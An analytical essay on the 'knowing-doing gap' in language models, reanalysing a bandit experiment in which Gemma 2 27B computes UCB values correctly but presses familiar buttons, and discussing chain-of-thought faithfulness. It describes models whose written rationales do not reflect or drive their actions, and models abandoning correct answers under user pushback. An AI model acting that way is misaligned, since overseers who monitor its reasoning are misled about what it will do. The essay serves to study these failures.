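# Knowing-doing gaps in language models: unfaithful reasoning or failed action selection

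## The gap and the two explanations of it

The knowing-doing gap is a failure in which a language model shows that it knows the right action in a decision task but takes a different one. An early, simple example comes from NetHack, a dungeon game in which the player has to work downwards level by level. Climbing the stairs on the first level leaves the dungeon and ends the game. For *BALROG*, a benchmark built from six game environments, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) ran GPT-4o and other models of that year on NetHack and found that they often left the dungeon shortly after starting. When asked in a separate conversation what leaving the first level does, the models correctly answered that it means instant death. GPT-4o also often died from eating rotten food, which it described as very dangerous when asked directly.

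The researchers also asked seven models five questions about the game. They graded each answer by hand, then the conclusion the model drew from it, then whether the model's play avoided the corresponding mistake. GPT-4o earned at least partial credit for all five answers but still failed in play on both the food and the stairs. Gemini 1.5 Flash, in contrast, got the question about overeating wrong but earned at least partial credit for avoiding overeating in play. A model can evidently avoid a mistake without knowing about it, so good play is weak evidence of knowledge.

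In these games, the models showed their knowledge in one conversation and acted in another. During play they were asked only for their next action, so there was no written reasoning to compare with the move. Failure to recall the danger mid-game, when no question brought it up, cannot fully explain the gap, because models also died from overeating when the prompt included advice against it.

Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) described the same split in chess in *LMAct*, a benchmark they developed at the same time. Leading models could explain the game in expert detail but lacked what the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called "know-how". They nearly always lost to the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting, which the researchers had weakened further, and examples of expert games in the prompt did not help. The scores in both benchmarks are for 2024 models and are now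 out of date. The term "knowing-doing gap" is still used, but more broadly. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to a model that writes a correct algorithm and then fails to execute it. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) finds that the gap "is not one phenomenon", because the model may fail to combine facts, follow an irrelevant cue or choose the wrong next sub-goal, depending on the system and the situation.

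In the narrower version that raises a question about reasoning, the model works out the right action in its rationale (its reasoning text, or chain of thought) and then takes a different one. To study this version, researchers need a task in which they can compute the right action at every step, which they cannot do in NetHack.

### Bandit tasks and the UCB rule

A bandit task is a repeated choice among options, called "arms" after slot machines. Each arm gives rewards that vary around an average, and the player can learn that average only by trying the arm. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) used a version in which the prompt puts the model in a room with coloured buttons and gives it 50 presses. Before each press, the prompt lists the earlier presses and their rewards. The model then writes its thinking, followed by its action in a fixed format.

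The task is difficult because it poses the dilemma of exploration and exploitation that *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) describes. A player who always presses the button with the best record so far may never find a better one, but a player who keeps sampling every button wastes presses on bad ones.

The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, settles the trade-off with a single number per arm. In the form that *Improved Regret Bounds for the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem* gives, the player chooses the arm with the highest value of

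UCB value = average reward + √(2 ln(t) / n)

where t is the number of steps so far, n is the number of times the player has tried that arm, and ln is the natural logarithm. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as n grows, and it creeps up for every arm that the player leaves alone, because t keeps rising while that arm's n stands still. The sum works as a cautious ceiling: with high probability the arm's true average lies below it.

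Suppose that a player has made ten presses in a room with three buttons.

| Button | Times tried | Average reward | Bonus | UCB value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 6 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.68 |
| Green | 4 | 0.50 | 1.07 | 1.57 |
| Blue | 0 | none yet | infinite | infinite |

The rule chooses blue first because the bonus has no upper limit when n is zero, so an untried arm's value is treated as infinite. This makes sense without the formula, since nothing the player has seen limits what blue might pay, and trying it takes only one press. If blue then pays 0.2, its value falls to about 2.39, which is still the highest of the three. If it kept paying 0.2, the rule would choose it three times in all before going back to red. Schmied and colleagues replace the fixed 2 in the bonus with an adjustable constant. Changing the constant changes how long the rule keeps exploring, but as long as the constant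 is positive, an untried arm still comes first.

In the bandit experiment, the optimal action is the arm with the highest UCB value, here blue. The greedy action is the arm with the highest UCB value among those already tried, here red. A model shows the gap when it writes out the values, ranks blue first and then presses red. Google's Gemma 2 27B often did this in the experiment, which Schmied and colleagues first reported in 2025.

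### Two routes to the action

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible token from all the text so far. When the model in the button room has to name a colour, that text includes the instructions, the list of past presses and the rationale it has just written. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models for self-consistency, describes the model as first sampling a chain of thought given the prompt, then sampling an answer given both the prompt and the chain of thought. The past presses can therefore still influence the answer directly, and the model may name a different colour from the one in the last sentence of its rationale.

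So the history can affect the action by two routes. The first goes through the rationale, where the model uses the list of rewards to calculate counts, averages and UCB values, then states a conclusion ("press blue") that raises the probability of the token "blue". The second goes directly from history to action and skips the calculation. In the example, the list of past presses contains "red" six times, mostly with good rewards, and never contains "blue", so any direct effect of the list probably favours red.

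*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the same two routes for question answering and shows an example of the direct one, in which a misleading hint in the prompt changes the model's final answer while the rationale stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint. *CASE* (2026) sets the strictest standard, under which a process is faithful only if the instruction influences the answer solely through the chain of thought. It also notes that the model computes its answer using internal states at the rationale's positions, and that these states already depend on the instruction. They can therefore carry information about past rewards that doesn't appear in the rationale's words, which makes the two routes harder to separate in a real model than in theory.

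The two explanations of the gap differ in whether the written reasoning affects the action. If the reasoning is a post-hoc rationale, it has no effect. The model writes a correct UCB calculation because the prompt asks for one, but the history alone determines which button it presses. If the model fails at action selection, the correct reasoning does make it more likely to press blue, but the direct route from the history to the action has a stronger effect, so it still presses red.

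A simplified sum makes the difference exact. Let s be the log-odds of blue against red at the moment of choice, so that blue is likelier when s is positive. Suppose that s = d + r, where d is the contribution of the direct route and r is that of a correct rationale, although real models may not combine the two by simple addition. The model presses the wrong button when d + r is negative. If the rationale is post hoc, r = 0, whereas in an action-selection failure r is positive but too small to outweigh a negative d.

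If d = −2.2, the probability of blue is about 10%. It stays at 10% with a post-hoc rationale. With r = 1.8 it rises to about 40%, which is a large effect, but red is still more likely. At a sampling temperature of zero, the default for evaluation in the work of Schmied and colleagues, a model always gives its most probable token, so it would press red every time in both cases. We therefore cannot tell which explanation is right from how often reasoning and action disagree, even if they disagree very often.

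The post-hoc explanation is an odd fit for this gap. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes the familiar kind of rationalisation, in which logically correct steps have nothing to do with the true factors behind a conclusion. People who rationalise usually defend what they did, but a model in the button room writes a case for blue and presses red, so its text does not justify what it did. This is only weak evidence against the post-hoc explanation, because a model that has learned to produce textbook calculations on request could produce one here whether or not any later step uses it.

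Which explanation is correct matters in practice to anyone who monitors a model by reading its rationales. If r is zero, the rationales don't help predict what the model will do, and training it to reason better would not change its actions. If r is positive, better reasoning already has some effect on its actions, and the problem to work on is the model's bias toward familiar rewards.

The error may also lie inside the rationale. The model may compute the three values correctly but then write that it will press red. Its action then matches its text, and the error occurred before the action. *FACT-E* (2026) allows for this case by scoring the logical links between the steps of a chain separately from the link between the chain and the answer.

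### Three meanings of "faithful"

Both explanations invite the question whether the rationale is faithful, and researchers use that word for at least three things.

One sense of faithfulness is influence, meaning that the text is faithful if it affects the action. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) describes a line of work that tests this by changing the chain of thought and checking whether the answer changes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) draws a further distinction within influence, between whether a model needs its chain of thought and whether a wrong chain constrains what follows. A model might reach the right answer without any text, yet go wrong if someone inserts an error in the text.

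Another sense is disclosure, in which the text is faithful if it reports the real causes of the action. This is the usual sense in interpretability research, and *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought* (2024) defines it as "accurately representing the reasoning process behind the model's decision". *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* adds that the text must include every critical cause. Researchers often test disclosure by adding a misleading cue to the prompt and checking whether the rationale mentions it. A text can influence an answer and still omit the cue that decided it, and *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* calls the relation between influence and disclosure unclear.

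The last is agreement, meaning that the action matches the stated conclusion. Checking this only requires comparing two pieces of text, so it is the easiest of the three to measure and to over-interpret. If the direct route and the calculation both favour red, the action will match the conclusion even if the conclusion had no effect on it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites a related criticism by Parcalabescu and Frank that existing faithfulness tests can be seen as measuring the consistency of a model's outputs rather than its internal workings. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that the same two researchers found that different measures of faithfulness gave divergent results on the same data.

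The table applies the three meanings to the button room, where the model has calculated correctly that blue comes first and has pressed red.

| What went wrong | Influence | Disclosure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc rationale | None | Fails | Fails |
| Action-selection failure | Some, but too little | Fails | Fails |
| Error inside the rationale (the text concludes "red") | Possible | Open | Holds |

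Disclosure fails in both of the first two rows because the text explains why blue is the right choice but omits whatever drew the model to red. Such an omission would be good evidence that the rationale is an incomplete account of the choice, but it would not be evidence about whether r is zero. The two explanations differ only in influence. To measure it, a researcher has to change the rationale while holding the history fixed and see whether the model's probability of choosing each button changes.

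## How the gap was measured in a bandit task

To measure the gap in the bandit task, Schmied and colleagues had to know, for every press, which button came out best in the model's own calculation and which one it pressed. They ordinarily prompt the model only for short step-by-step thinking, which doesn't reliably record the calculation. They therefore wrote a separate prompt instructing Gemma 2 27B to write down the UCB algorithm, compute a value for every button (approximately if necessary), and then choose its action according to those values.

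The model played 64 separate bandits for 50 presses each, making 3,200 decisions in total. Each answer could run to 2,048 tokens, eight times the usual limit in the experiments, to leave room for the written arithmetic. The smaller Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, struggled to compute the values and put them in the required format. The test therefore covers only the largest of the three, and the best-known figures on the knowing-doing gap describe that single model from 2024.

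### Scoring "knowing" and "doing"

The model had to put its UCB values in a marked block. The researchers compared these with the true values, recomputed from the same history, and counted the rationale as correct if the same arm had the highest value in both sets. They did not require the numbers to match, because the model was often slightly off with logarithms and square roots. In the room where red, green and blue have true values of 1.68, 1.57 and infinity, a model that writes 1.9, 1.4 and infinity still passes.

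To score "doing", they took the last action in the answer that was in the fixed format and labelled it optimal (best of all arms), greedy (best of those already tried) or "other". An arm that was both optimal and greedy counted as optimal. When an answer contained no valid action, the software pressed a button at random, which could create mismatches unrelated to the model's choice. This probably matters little here, because Gemma 2 27B gave no invalid actions when it wrote out its reasoning in a ten-button test with the ordinary prompt.

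The score for knowing depends only on the values calculated in the rationale, so a rationale that ranks blue first and then concludes "press red" counts as correct. The paper's only sample answer has this form. The score therefore can't distinguish a model whose text goes wrong after the calculation from one whose action doesn't match its text.

### The confusion matrix

The results form a table of six cells, each a percentage of all steps.

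| | Greedy action | Optimal action | Other action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rationale | 58.1 | 21.6 | 10.6 | 90.3 |
| Incorrect rationale | 7.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 9.8 |

In 58.1% of all steps, the model computed a correct rationale but chose the greedy action, and in 21.6% it computed a correct rationale and chose the optimal one. Because rationales were correct in 90.3% of steps, the greedy share among correct rationales is 58.1/90.3, or about 64%, and the optimal share is about 24%. Schmied and colleagues give the 64% figure in their introduction, but they also write that the model often selects the greedy action (58%) over the optimal one (21%) "even for correctly computed rationales". That wording makes the much-quoted 58% sound like a share of correct rationales rather than of all steps.

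There is also a smaller inconsistency in the share of correct rationales. It is 87% in the main text and 89% in the appendix, both of which refer to this matrix, but the cells in the matrix's top row add up to 90.3%. Only 90.3% fits the 64% in the introduction, since 58.1/87 is 67% and 58.1/89 is 65%. The main text of the first version, which Schmied and colleagues released in April 2025, already had the 87%, 58% and 21%. The differences are too small to change the finding, but the cells are the better starting point for further calculations.

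Later summaries can overstate the result. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), a supply-chain benchmark paper, says that models give correct rationales for 87% of decisions but still take the greedy action. This omits the roughly one quarter of correct rationales that the model did act on.

### What a greedy press means

Once the model has tried every button, the best button it has tried is also the best overall, so pressing it counts as optimal. An action can be greedy without being optimal only if the model has never tried the button with the highest UCB value. The two greedy cells in the matrix add up to 65.3% of all steps. In each of those steps, the model pressed the best button it had already tried while at least one other was still untried.

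The gap in this experiment is thus mostly a failure to try new arms. Consistent with this, the models chose much better once a rule had made them try every arm at the start. The experiment gives little evidence about whether the model would act on a close comparison between two arms it had already tried, such as 1.68 against 1.57.

The model also needs to do less to count as "knowing", because an untried button has an infinite value and can be ranked first without any logarithms. The model only has to identify which colour is missing from the list of past presses and write infinity beside it. At least 64% of the correct rationales, those that came before a greedy press, needed only this to pass. The 90% score is therefore weak evidence that Gemma 2 27B can do UCB arithmetic in general. However, the failure to act is more puzzling when the knowledge that the model failed to use was so simple.

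Schmied and colleagues do not state how many buttons this test used. Their bandit experiments use 5, 10 or 20, and their neighbouring analyses of the same model mostly use 10. The number affects how we should read the optimal cells, which together make up 22.2% of steps, or about 11 of the 50 presses in a game. Once the model has tried every button, "optimal" just means choosing well among familiar ones. With ten buttons, the model can press an untried one at most ten times, so on average at least one of the 11 optimal presses must have come after that point. With five buttons, at least six must have. With twenty, all 11 could have been presses of new buttons.

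They also don't explain how they handled ties, which matter because all untried buttons share the value of infinity. The software may have accepted any untried button as the optimal action, or only the first in some fixed order. Under the stricter rule, pressing a different untried button would have been counted as "other", even though it was a correct choice under UCB. In the worst case, every "other" press in the top row was of this kind, and the model acted on (21.6 + 10.6)/90.3, or 36%, of its correct rationales instead of 24%. The stricter rule might also have marked some correct rationales as wrong. It could not have caused the press of an untried button to be counted as greedy, because a greedy press always goes to a button the model has tried before.

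The 3,200 decisions are also not fully independent, because each choice in a game can depend on the model's earlier ones. If the model settles on green after eight presses and never tries the remaining buttons, each of the other 42 presses counts as another failure to act, although they might be better counted as one long failure. Gemma 2 27B behaved much like this with the ordinary prompt and ten buttons. It tried about 65% of the buttons on average, hardly any of them for the first time after the tenth press, and it did not resume exploring when the researchers extended the game to 100 presses. The 64% figure therefore depends on how long the model stays stuck as well as how easily it gets stuck, and the number of games, 64, is a better guide to the amount of evidence than the number of decisions.

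### Correct and incorrect rationales compared

If the rationale influences the action, we expect the model to choose better actions after a correct rationale than after an incorrect one. We can compare the two cases by dividing each cell by its row total.

| | Greedy | Optimal | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a correct rationale | 64% | 24% | 12% |
| After an incorrect rationale | 73% | 6% | 20% |

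The model pressed the optimal button about four times as often after a correct rationale as after an incorrect one. This correlation does not show that the rationale influenced the action, because something else could produce both the correct rationale and the optimal action. If the rationale did have some influence, that would favour an action-selection failure over a post-hoc rationale.

The step number is an obvious candidate. Early in the game the history is short, which makes the calculation easy, and the model is still sampling new buttons. Later the history is long, which makes mistakes more likely, and the model has settled on a favourite. Here is an invented example in which the rationale has no influence at all:

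- In the first 10 presses, the rationale is always correct and the model presses the optimal button 90% of the time.
- In the other 40 presses, the rationale is correct 88% of the time and the model presses the optimal button 5% of the time, whether or not the rationale is correct.

On average, the rationale is correct in 45.2 of the game's 50 presses, and 10.76 of those (24%) are optimal. It is incorrect in the other 4.8, of which 0.24 (5%) are optimal. The rationale has no effect on the presses here, yet these results almost exactly match the real data, including the 90% of rationales that are correct.

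The example shows that the post-hoc explanation is consistent with these figures, but not that the step number is the true explanation. Real games surely don't divide so neatly. Comparing correct and incorrect rationales at the same step, with the same number of untried buttons, would be more informative, but the published matrix doesn't allow this because it pools all steps.

Another problem with the bottom row is that the researchers define the optimal action by the UCB rule, and after an incorrect rationale this is no longer the button the model ranked first. A model that always followed its own values would press the optimal button 100% of the time in the top row and never in the bottom row. Its greedy presses in the bottom row might therefore involve no gap. If the model overlooks the untried buttons, ranks red first and presses red, it has acted on its incorrect rationale.

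This matters for comparing the two greedy shares, 64% and 73%. The 64% consists of presses that went against the model's calculation, while much of the 73% may consist of presses that agreed with it, so their similarity may not mean that the model tends to press its best familiar button whatever it writes. To find out, we would need to know how often the action matched the arm that the model had ranked first, which the matrix doesn't record. The bottom row is also small, with about 310 decisions, of which only about 20 were optimal.

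### Whether the prompt is to blame

One might object that Gemma 2 27B misunderstood the task. It may have treated "according to the computed quantities" as loose advice, or not recognised that an infinite value is higher than a finite one.

Schmied and colleagues tried to rule this out in preliminary experiments with stronger prompts. Some forcefully told the model to prioritize untried actions and to prefer actions with high or infinite UCB values. Others added a hint that an action with an infinite value is strictly better than the rest and that the model should always prefer it. The findings "remained similar". This answers the simplest form of the objection well, because an instruction that states the right choice outright is hard to misunderstand. However, they give no figures for these runs, so we can't tell whether the greedy share stayed at 64% or fell to, say, 50%. The wording may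 still have had a moderate effect.

In a separate test of exploration, the researchers replaced the room of coloured buttons with a plainer description of numbered arms. Gemma 2 27B then tried almost 90% of the arms in a ten-arm game, up from about 65%, and 60% in a twenty-arm game, up from about 45%. Since the gap, as they score it, consists mostly of leaving arms untried, it would probably be smaller with numbered arms too, but they report the matrix only for buttons. The order of the prompt seems to matter less. The 2B model stopped exploring after a handful of steps however they arranged the task description, the output instructions and the history.

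The model may also have had conflicting instructions. The standard button prompt sets the goal of maximising total reward over the 50 presses, and the UCB rule is not always the best way to do that in a short game. With 20 arms, the rule uses at least 20 of the 50 presses to try each arm once. Gemma 2 9B and 27B ended with less regret (reward lost compared with always pressing the best arm) than the UCB player in this setting, which Schmied and colleagues attribute to the limited number of steps. If the special prompt kept the sentence about total reward, which seems likely, a model that broke the UCB rule by pressing a good familiar button was arguably still following the instruction to maximise reward.

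There is still a gap, because the model was told to follow the values and did not. But "optimal" here means the action that UCB prescribes, so a model that chooses a different action is not necessarily giving up reward.

### Later uses of the test

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGuide*, trained small models to answer questions about scientific papers by drafting a plan before acting and then following it, with separate rewards for the draft and the solution. They hoped this would narrow the knowing-doing gap in general, so they gave the trained model the same bandit test. As in the original, it played 64 games of 50 presses, but each room had only three buttons and the prompt included the UCB formula.

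| | Correct rationale (share of all steps) | Correct rationale and optimal action (share of all steps) | Correct rationales acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.7% | 5.7% | 41.6% |
| PaperGuide-7B, the same model after training | 16.5% | 8.3% | 50.3% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that their training reduced the gap. The direction of the change is encouraging, but the first column is a reason for caution. A model that named one of the three buttons at random would be right about a third of the time, and both models did far worse. The paper doesn't explain why. Many answers may have been counted as incorrect because they were not in the required format, in which case the score reflects formatting as well as knowledge. Random presses would also agree with a correct rationale about a third of the time, so 41.6% is not far above chance.

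Having only three buttons also changes what the test measures. A player who follows UCB has tried all three after three presses, and from then on the best button it has tried is the optimal one. Unless Qwen2.5-7B left a button untried for much of the game, most of its failures must have been of a different kind from those of Gemma 2 27B. Its 41.6% and Gemma's 24% are therefore not comparable, and they aren't evidence that the smaller model is better at acting on what it knows.

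As of October 2026, no one appears to have published UCB test results for any of the leading models released this year, so it is unknown whether they would show the same gap. The closest evidence comes from tests that define knowing and doing differently.

In the supply-chain benchmark by Deb and Krishnan, a model manages the stock of an electronics importer for 26 weeks. It has to infer hidden problems, such as a congested port or a failing supplier, from noisy weekly reports, and it must write a rationale with every order. A second model reads only the rationale and lists the problems mentioned in it, and the researchers compare this list with the actual problems in the simulation. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 noticed 84–88% of the problems, usually within a week. But they ran out of stock in 24–34% of the weeks with a correct diagnosis, depending on the model.

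That apparently substantial gap is hard to interpret because the models ran out of stock in only 11–19% of the weeks when they missed the problem, which is less often than when they diagnosed it correctly. Deb and Krishnan give the likely reason, which is that a severe problem is both easier to notice and harder to withstand. Severity therefore makes a correct diagnosis look harmful, whereas the step number in the bandit data could make a correct rationale look helpful. A shortage can also result from an order placed weeks earlier, so it reflects the model's choice less directly than a button press does.

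In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave five frontier models a task closer to the button room. The models saw a list of earlier results and chose which experiments to run next in fields such as protein engineering and catalysis. When they reasoned before choosing, they mentioned exploration in 92% of their rationales but mostly picked candidates that resembled those already on the list. The strength of the intention to explore expressed in a rationale did not correlate with how rare or novel the chosen candidates were.

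Akke and colleagues explicitly reject calling this a knowing-doing gap. They think the models try to act on their intention to explore but can't find the candidates about which least is known, because they rely too heavily on the data in the prompt. When the researchers removed the list of earlier results, the models explored again. This conclusion doesn't contradict the bandit result, since an intention to explore is much vaguer than a calculation that ranks one particular button first. A model can form that intention without working out how to carry it out, whereas Gemma 2 27B had usually worked out that it should press an untried button next.

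## Where in the written answer the error falls

Schmied and colleagues print one complete answer by Gemma 2 27B to illustrate the knowing-doing gap. The model gives the untried buttons an infinite value, writes that green has the highest value, and presses green. The action matches the sentence just before it, so the mistake came earlier, in the reasoning.

### The printed answer

The model had pressed blue four times, green seven times, and no other button. It wrote down the UCB formula with the constant 2, then calculated an average and a UCB value for each button. The table lists the model's figures beside the correct ones.

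| Button | Times tried | Average (model) | Average (correct) | UCB value (model) | UCB value (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 4 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.17 | 1.58 |
| Green | 7 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 1.47 | 1.62 |
| All others | 0 | 0 | none yet | infinite | infinite |

The correct value for blue is 0.49 + √(2 ln(11) / 4), or 0.49 + 1.09. For green it is 0.79 + √(2 ln(11) / 7), or 0.79 + 0.83. The model's average for green is too high, and its bonuses for blue (0.68) and green (0.55) are both too small.

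Its ranking is still right, with the untried buttons first, then green, then blue. The order of green and blue is right partly by luck, because green's true lead over blue is only 0.04 and the model's errors happened to increase it to 0.30. Similar errors in the other direction would have put blue ahead. But no error in the finite values could have moved the untried buttons from the top, so the answer passes the researchers' test of "knowing".

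The model then wrote, "The button with the highest UCB value is green." This is false by the model's own figures, and it chose green in the next line. Under the researchers' scoring, this answer is an example of the gap because the values are right and the press is greedy, but the action matched the model's stated conclusion. The model answered at a temperature of zero, so each word of the false sentence was the most probable continuation, not the result of random sampling.

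The model starts turning away from the untried buttons even before that sentence. Next to their infinite value, it added in brackets, "We'll explore these later". It had no record of this plan at the next press, because the prompt lists only the earlier presses and their rewards, not what the model wrote about them. It could therefore put off exploring in the same words at every press until the game ended.

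In its calculation, the model also grouped the untried buttons as "other buttons" instead of naming them, so blue and green were the only colours with their own values when it wrote its conclusion. This may have made the infinite value easier to overlook. The answers behind the published percentages may have listed every button by name, because they had to give their values in a marked block, which the printed answer lacks.

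### Three places where an answer can break

Once the values are right, an answer can still go wrong at three points.

The model may draw a wrong conclusion from its values, as it does in the printed answer. If it then presses the button its conclusion favours, the action matches the rationale, and the error is within the rationale.

The model may contradict its own conclusion, for example by writing that it should press yellow and then giving green as its action. This is the only kind of error in which the action does not match the rationale.

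The software may press a button that the model did not choose. It takes the last action in the fixed format, so if a model gave green and then added, in the same format, that it would try yellow next time, the software would press yellow. It also replaces invalid actions with random presses, but these are rare, at most 3.19% for any model in the ten-button games with the ordinary prompt. Many of the invalid answers came on the first press, when the models had no history and often gave their action as "random". A random press does no harm at that point because every button is untried.

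The usual score combines all three. Wang and colleagues, who reused the bandit test, write that any mismatch between reasoning and action "directly reflects a knowing-doing gap", although they compare the calculated scores with the chosen arm. Deb and Krishnan criticise benchmarks that compare an agent with an all-knowing reference player for similarly using one shortfall figure to cover both "did not know" and "knew but did not act". The bandit test separates these two cases, but a model that "knew but did not act" may have stopped following its reasoning at either of two points.

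### Scoring values, conclusion and action separately

A better score would record three things for each answer: which buttons have the highest written value, which button the model names in its stated conclusion, and which action it writes. A log of the executed press would also catch the software's errors. A program can extract everything except the conclusion, which a person or a second model must read. That reader should see the text only up to the action, because the action and any explanation after it would reveal the model's choice.

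Some answers will go straight from the values to the action and need a category of their own. Others will name several buttons. *CLARity* (2025), a study of consistency training on multiple-choice questions, counts a response as inconsistent when the reasoning finds several options plausible and the final answer contains only some of them. This rule would be too strict for the button room, where the model can press only one button. A model that concludes "press one of the untried buttons" and then presses yellow has followed its conclusion.

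An invented example shows what the usual score can hide. Two models each give 100 answers. All 200 answers have correct values, and at least one button is still untried when each answer is given.

| Stated conclusion | Action written | Button pressed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untried | Untried | Untried | 36 | 30 |
| Familiar | Familiar | Familiar | 60 | 6 |
| Untried | Familiar | Familiar | 3 | 56 |
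| Familiar | Untried | Untried | 0 | 6 |
| Untried | None valid | Familiar, at random | 1 | 2 |

Both models press a familiar button 64 times, so they have the same gap on the usual score. But model A's press matches its conclusion in 96 cases, and model B's in only 36. Someone monitoring model A could predict nearly all its presses from its conclusions, even though most of those conclusions contradict its own figures. Model B's conclusions would usually mislead them.

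The two models also require different fixes. Model A would have to draw the right conclusion from its values more often, since it does so in only 40 cases. Model B already does so in 88 cases, so better conclusions would hardly change what it presses. Six of model B's apparent successes are also contradictory, because its reasoning supported a familiar button and it then pressed an untried one.

### Why a wrong conclusion fits both explanations

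The list of past presses may have biased the model toward green before it wrote anything. That bias could have produced the false sentence and then the action, without the calculation affecting either. So the match between the model's written conclusion, "green", and its button press doesn't show that the rationale controlled the action.

Alternatively, the model may have made the comparison incorrectly. It had a finite value for each of two named buttons and an infinite one for an unnamed group, and it may have compared only the two named buttons. The rationale could then have completely controlled the action but reached the wrong result. This would be an ordinary reasoning error, which we could explain without a pull towards familiar rewards.

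An action-selection failure lies between these. The simplified sum d + r, where d is the direct effect of the history and r is the effect of correct reasoning, applies to the word "green" in the concluding sentence as well as to the action. The infinite value may have made the model more likely to favour an untried button in that sentence, but not by enough to outweigh the effect of green's rewards. If the calculation was post hoc, r was zero for that word too.

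The greedy presses persisted under prompts that spelled out the right choice, which is some evidence against a plain slip. The remark about exploring later also suggests that the model had not overlooked the untried buttons. Neither point shows whether the calculation influenced the conclusion. To find out, a researcher would have to change the values that come before the stated conclusion and measure how the conclusion responds.

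### The justification after the action

After the action, the printed answer continues with an explanation of the choice. The model first writes that UCB gives green a higher value because its average is "more reliable due to more observations". This is backwards, since the formula gives a smaller bonus to a button with more observations. Green beats blue because its higher average outweighs its smaller bonus. The model then writes that the untried buttons have infinite values and are "highly prioritized for exploration", but that green's value is "high enough to warrant another try", a threshold that UCB does not have.

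Because the model writes from left to right, this explanation is literally post hoc and cannot have influenced the action. The reasoning before the action could still have influenced it. A judge who reads the whole answer might easily confuse the two and conclude that the model's rationale argues for green throughout.

The explanation does matter for the argument that a post-hoc rationale would normally defend the press. In the printed answer, the model defends its press in its conclusion and again afterwards. The argument therefore applies only when the model contradicts its conclusion, and counting those cases would show how strong the argument is.

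### How often answers contradict the reasoning before them

Schmied and colleagues chose the printed answer as an illustration, and one example cannot show how common its pattern is. They do not count how many of the greedy presses that followed correct values came from wrong conclusions, so it could be nearly all of them or only a few. Other researchers have counted contradictions between reasoning and answer in different tasks.

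In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) had models evaluate chains of true-or-false operators step by step. Some operators had invented names, and the models were given a table defining each one. On chains of seven operations, Claude Sonnet 4 got 31 of 450 problems wrong, though every step of its reasoning was correct in all 31. In a separate set of 300 problems, it made 34 errors, each time computing "True" in the last step and then answering "False".

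The reasoning in these answers was easy to read. When the researchers showed the 31 chains to Claude in new conversations and asked for the value computed in the last step, it gave the right value every time. A prompt that made the model look up each step explicitly in the table removed all the errors in the 300-problem set, although the model's reasoning had been correct without that prompt.

Rao and colleagues then repeated the seven-step test at three temperatures and found the same pattern in 57, 53 and 51 of 900 answers, or about 6%. They conclude that the problem is structural, not random. This holds for the overall rate, but only 46% of the original 31 problems failed the same way again at temperature zero, the setting of the first run. The failure also depends on the model and the length of the chain. Claude's accuracy recovered at eight operations, and GPT-4o made no errors at seven.

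These cases look more like the model contradicting its conclusion than reaching a wrong one, because the last value in the chain is already the answer and the model has nothing left to compare. But the researchers compared that value with the declared answer, so their count would also include cases where the model wrote a false concluding sentence and then answered in line with it.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, come closer to scoring the stated conclusion separately. They studied reasoning models, some of which write a long trace before a separate reply to the user. After a correct first answer, the user challenged the model in eight further rounds without giving it new evidence. A judge model read only the trace and reported which option the tested model had settled on. In one example, the user asks "Are you sure?", and the model settles on the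 correct option, C, in its trace but gives D in its reply.

The main measure is how often the trace was still right when the answer first changed to a wrong one. The researchers ran Qwen3-32B on the same questions with its thinking mode on and off.

| Question set | Thinking mode | Questions on which the answer flipped | Trace still right at the first flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Consistency (general knowledge) | On | 12.0% | 50.7% |
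| MT-Consistency | Off | 30.1% | 12.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (14 subject areas) | On | 17.5% | 50.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Off | 37.1% | 14.6% |

In thinking mode, about half of the first flips contradicted the trace. Few answers flipped, so these contradictions occurred on about 6% of the questions in the first set and 9% in the second, over eight rounds of pressure. The 50.7% figure is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 39% to 62%.

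Li and colleagues take the drop with thinking off as causal evidence that reasoning creates the mismatch. Part of the drop may instead come from how the mismatch is measured, because when a model writes little besides its answer, the judge has little text in which to find a different conclusion. The judge also read at most 6,000 characters of each trace. If longer traces were cut at the end, the judge may have missed some late changes of conclusion. A second judge, GPT-4o, agreed with 86% of the contradictions it checked, found no clear conclusion in 13% and disagreed on 1%.

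In such models, a whole passage of text can come between the trace's conclusion and the final answer. When Li and colleagues measured Qwen's probabilities for the answer letters just after the trace, the correct letter was still the most probable in 84% of the contradictory cases. The reply can also add its own reasoning. In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) used traces with edited conclusions. For most of their models, about 30% of answers to hard science questions changed depending on whether the model explained itself before answering. A score for such a model should therefore record the trace's conclusion, any conclusion in the reply and the final answer.

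Contradictions can be much rarer without pressure from a user. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) reports them in 1.0% of GLM-4-Z1-32B's hallucinated answers on each of two sets of factual questions, and in 4.6% and 4.3% of DeepMath-Zero's. These percentages cover only hallucinated answers, so they don't give the rate for all answers.

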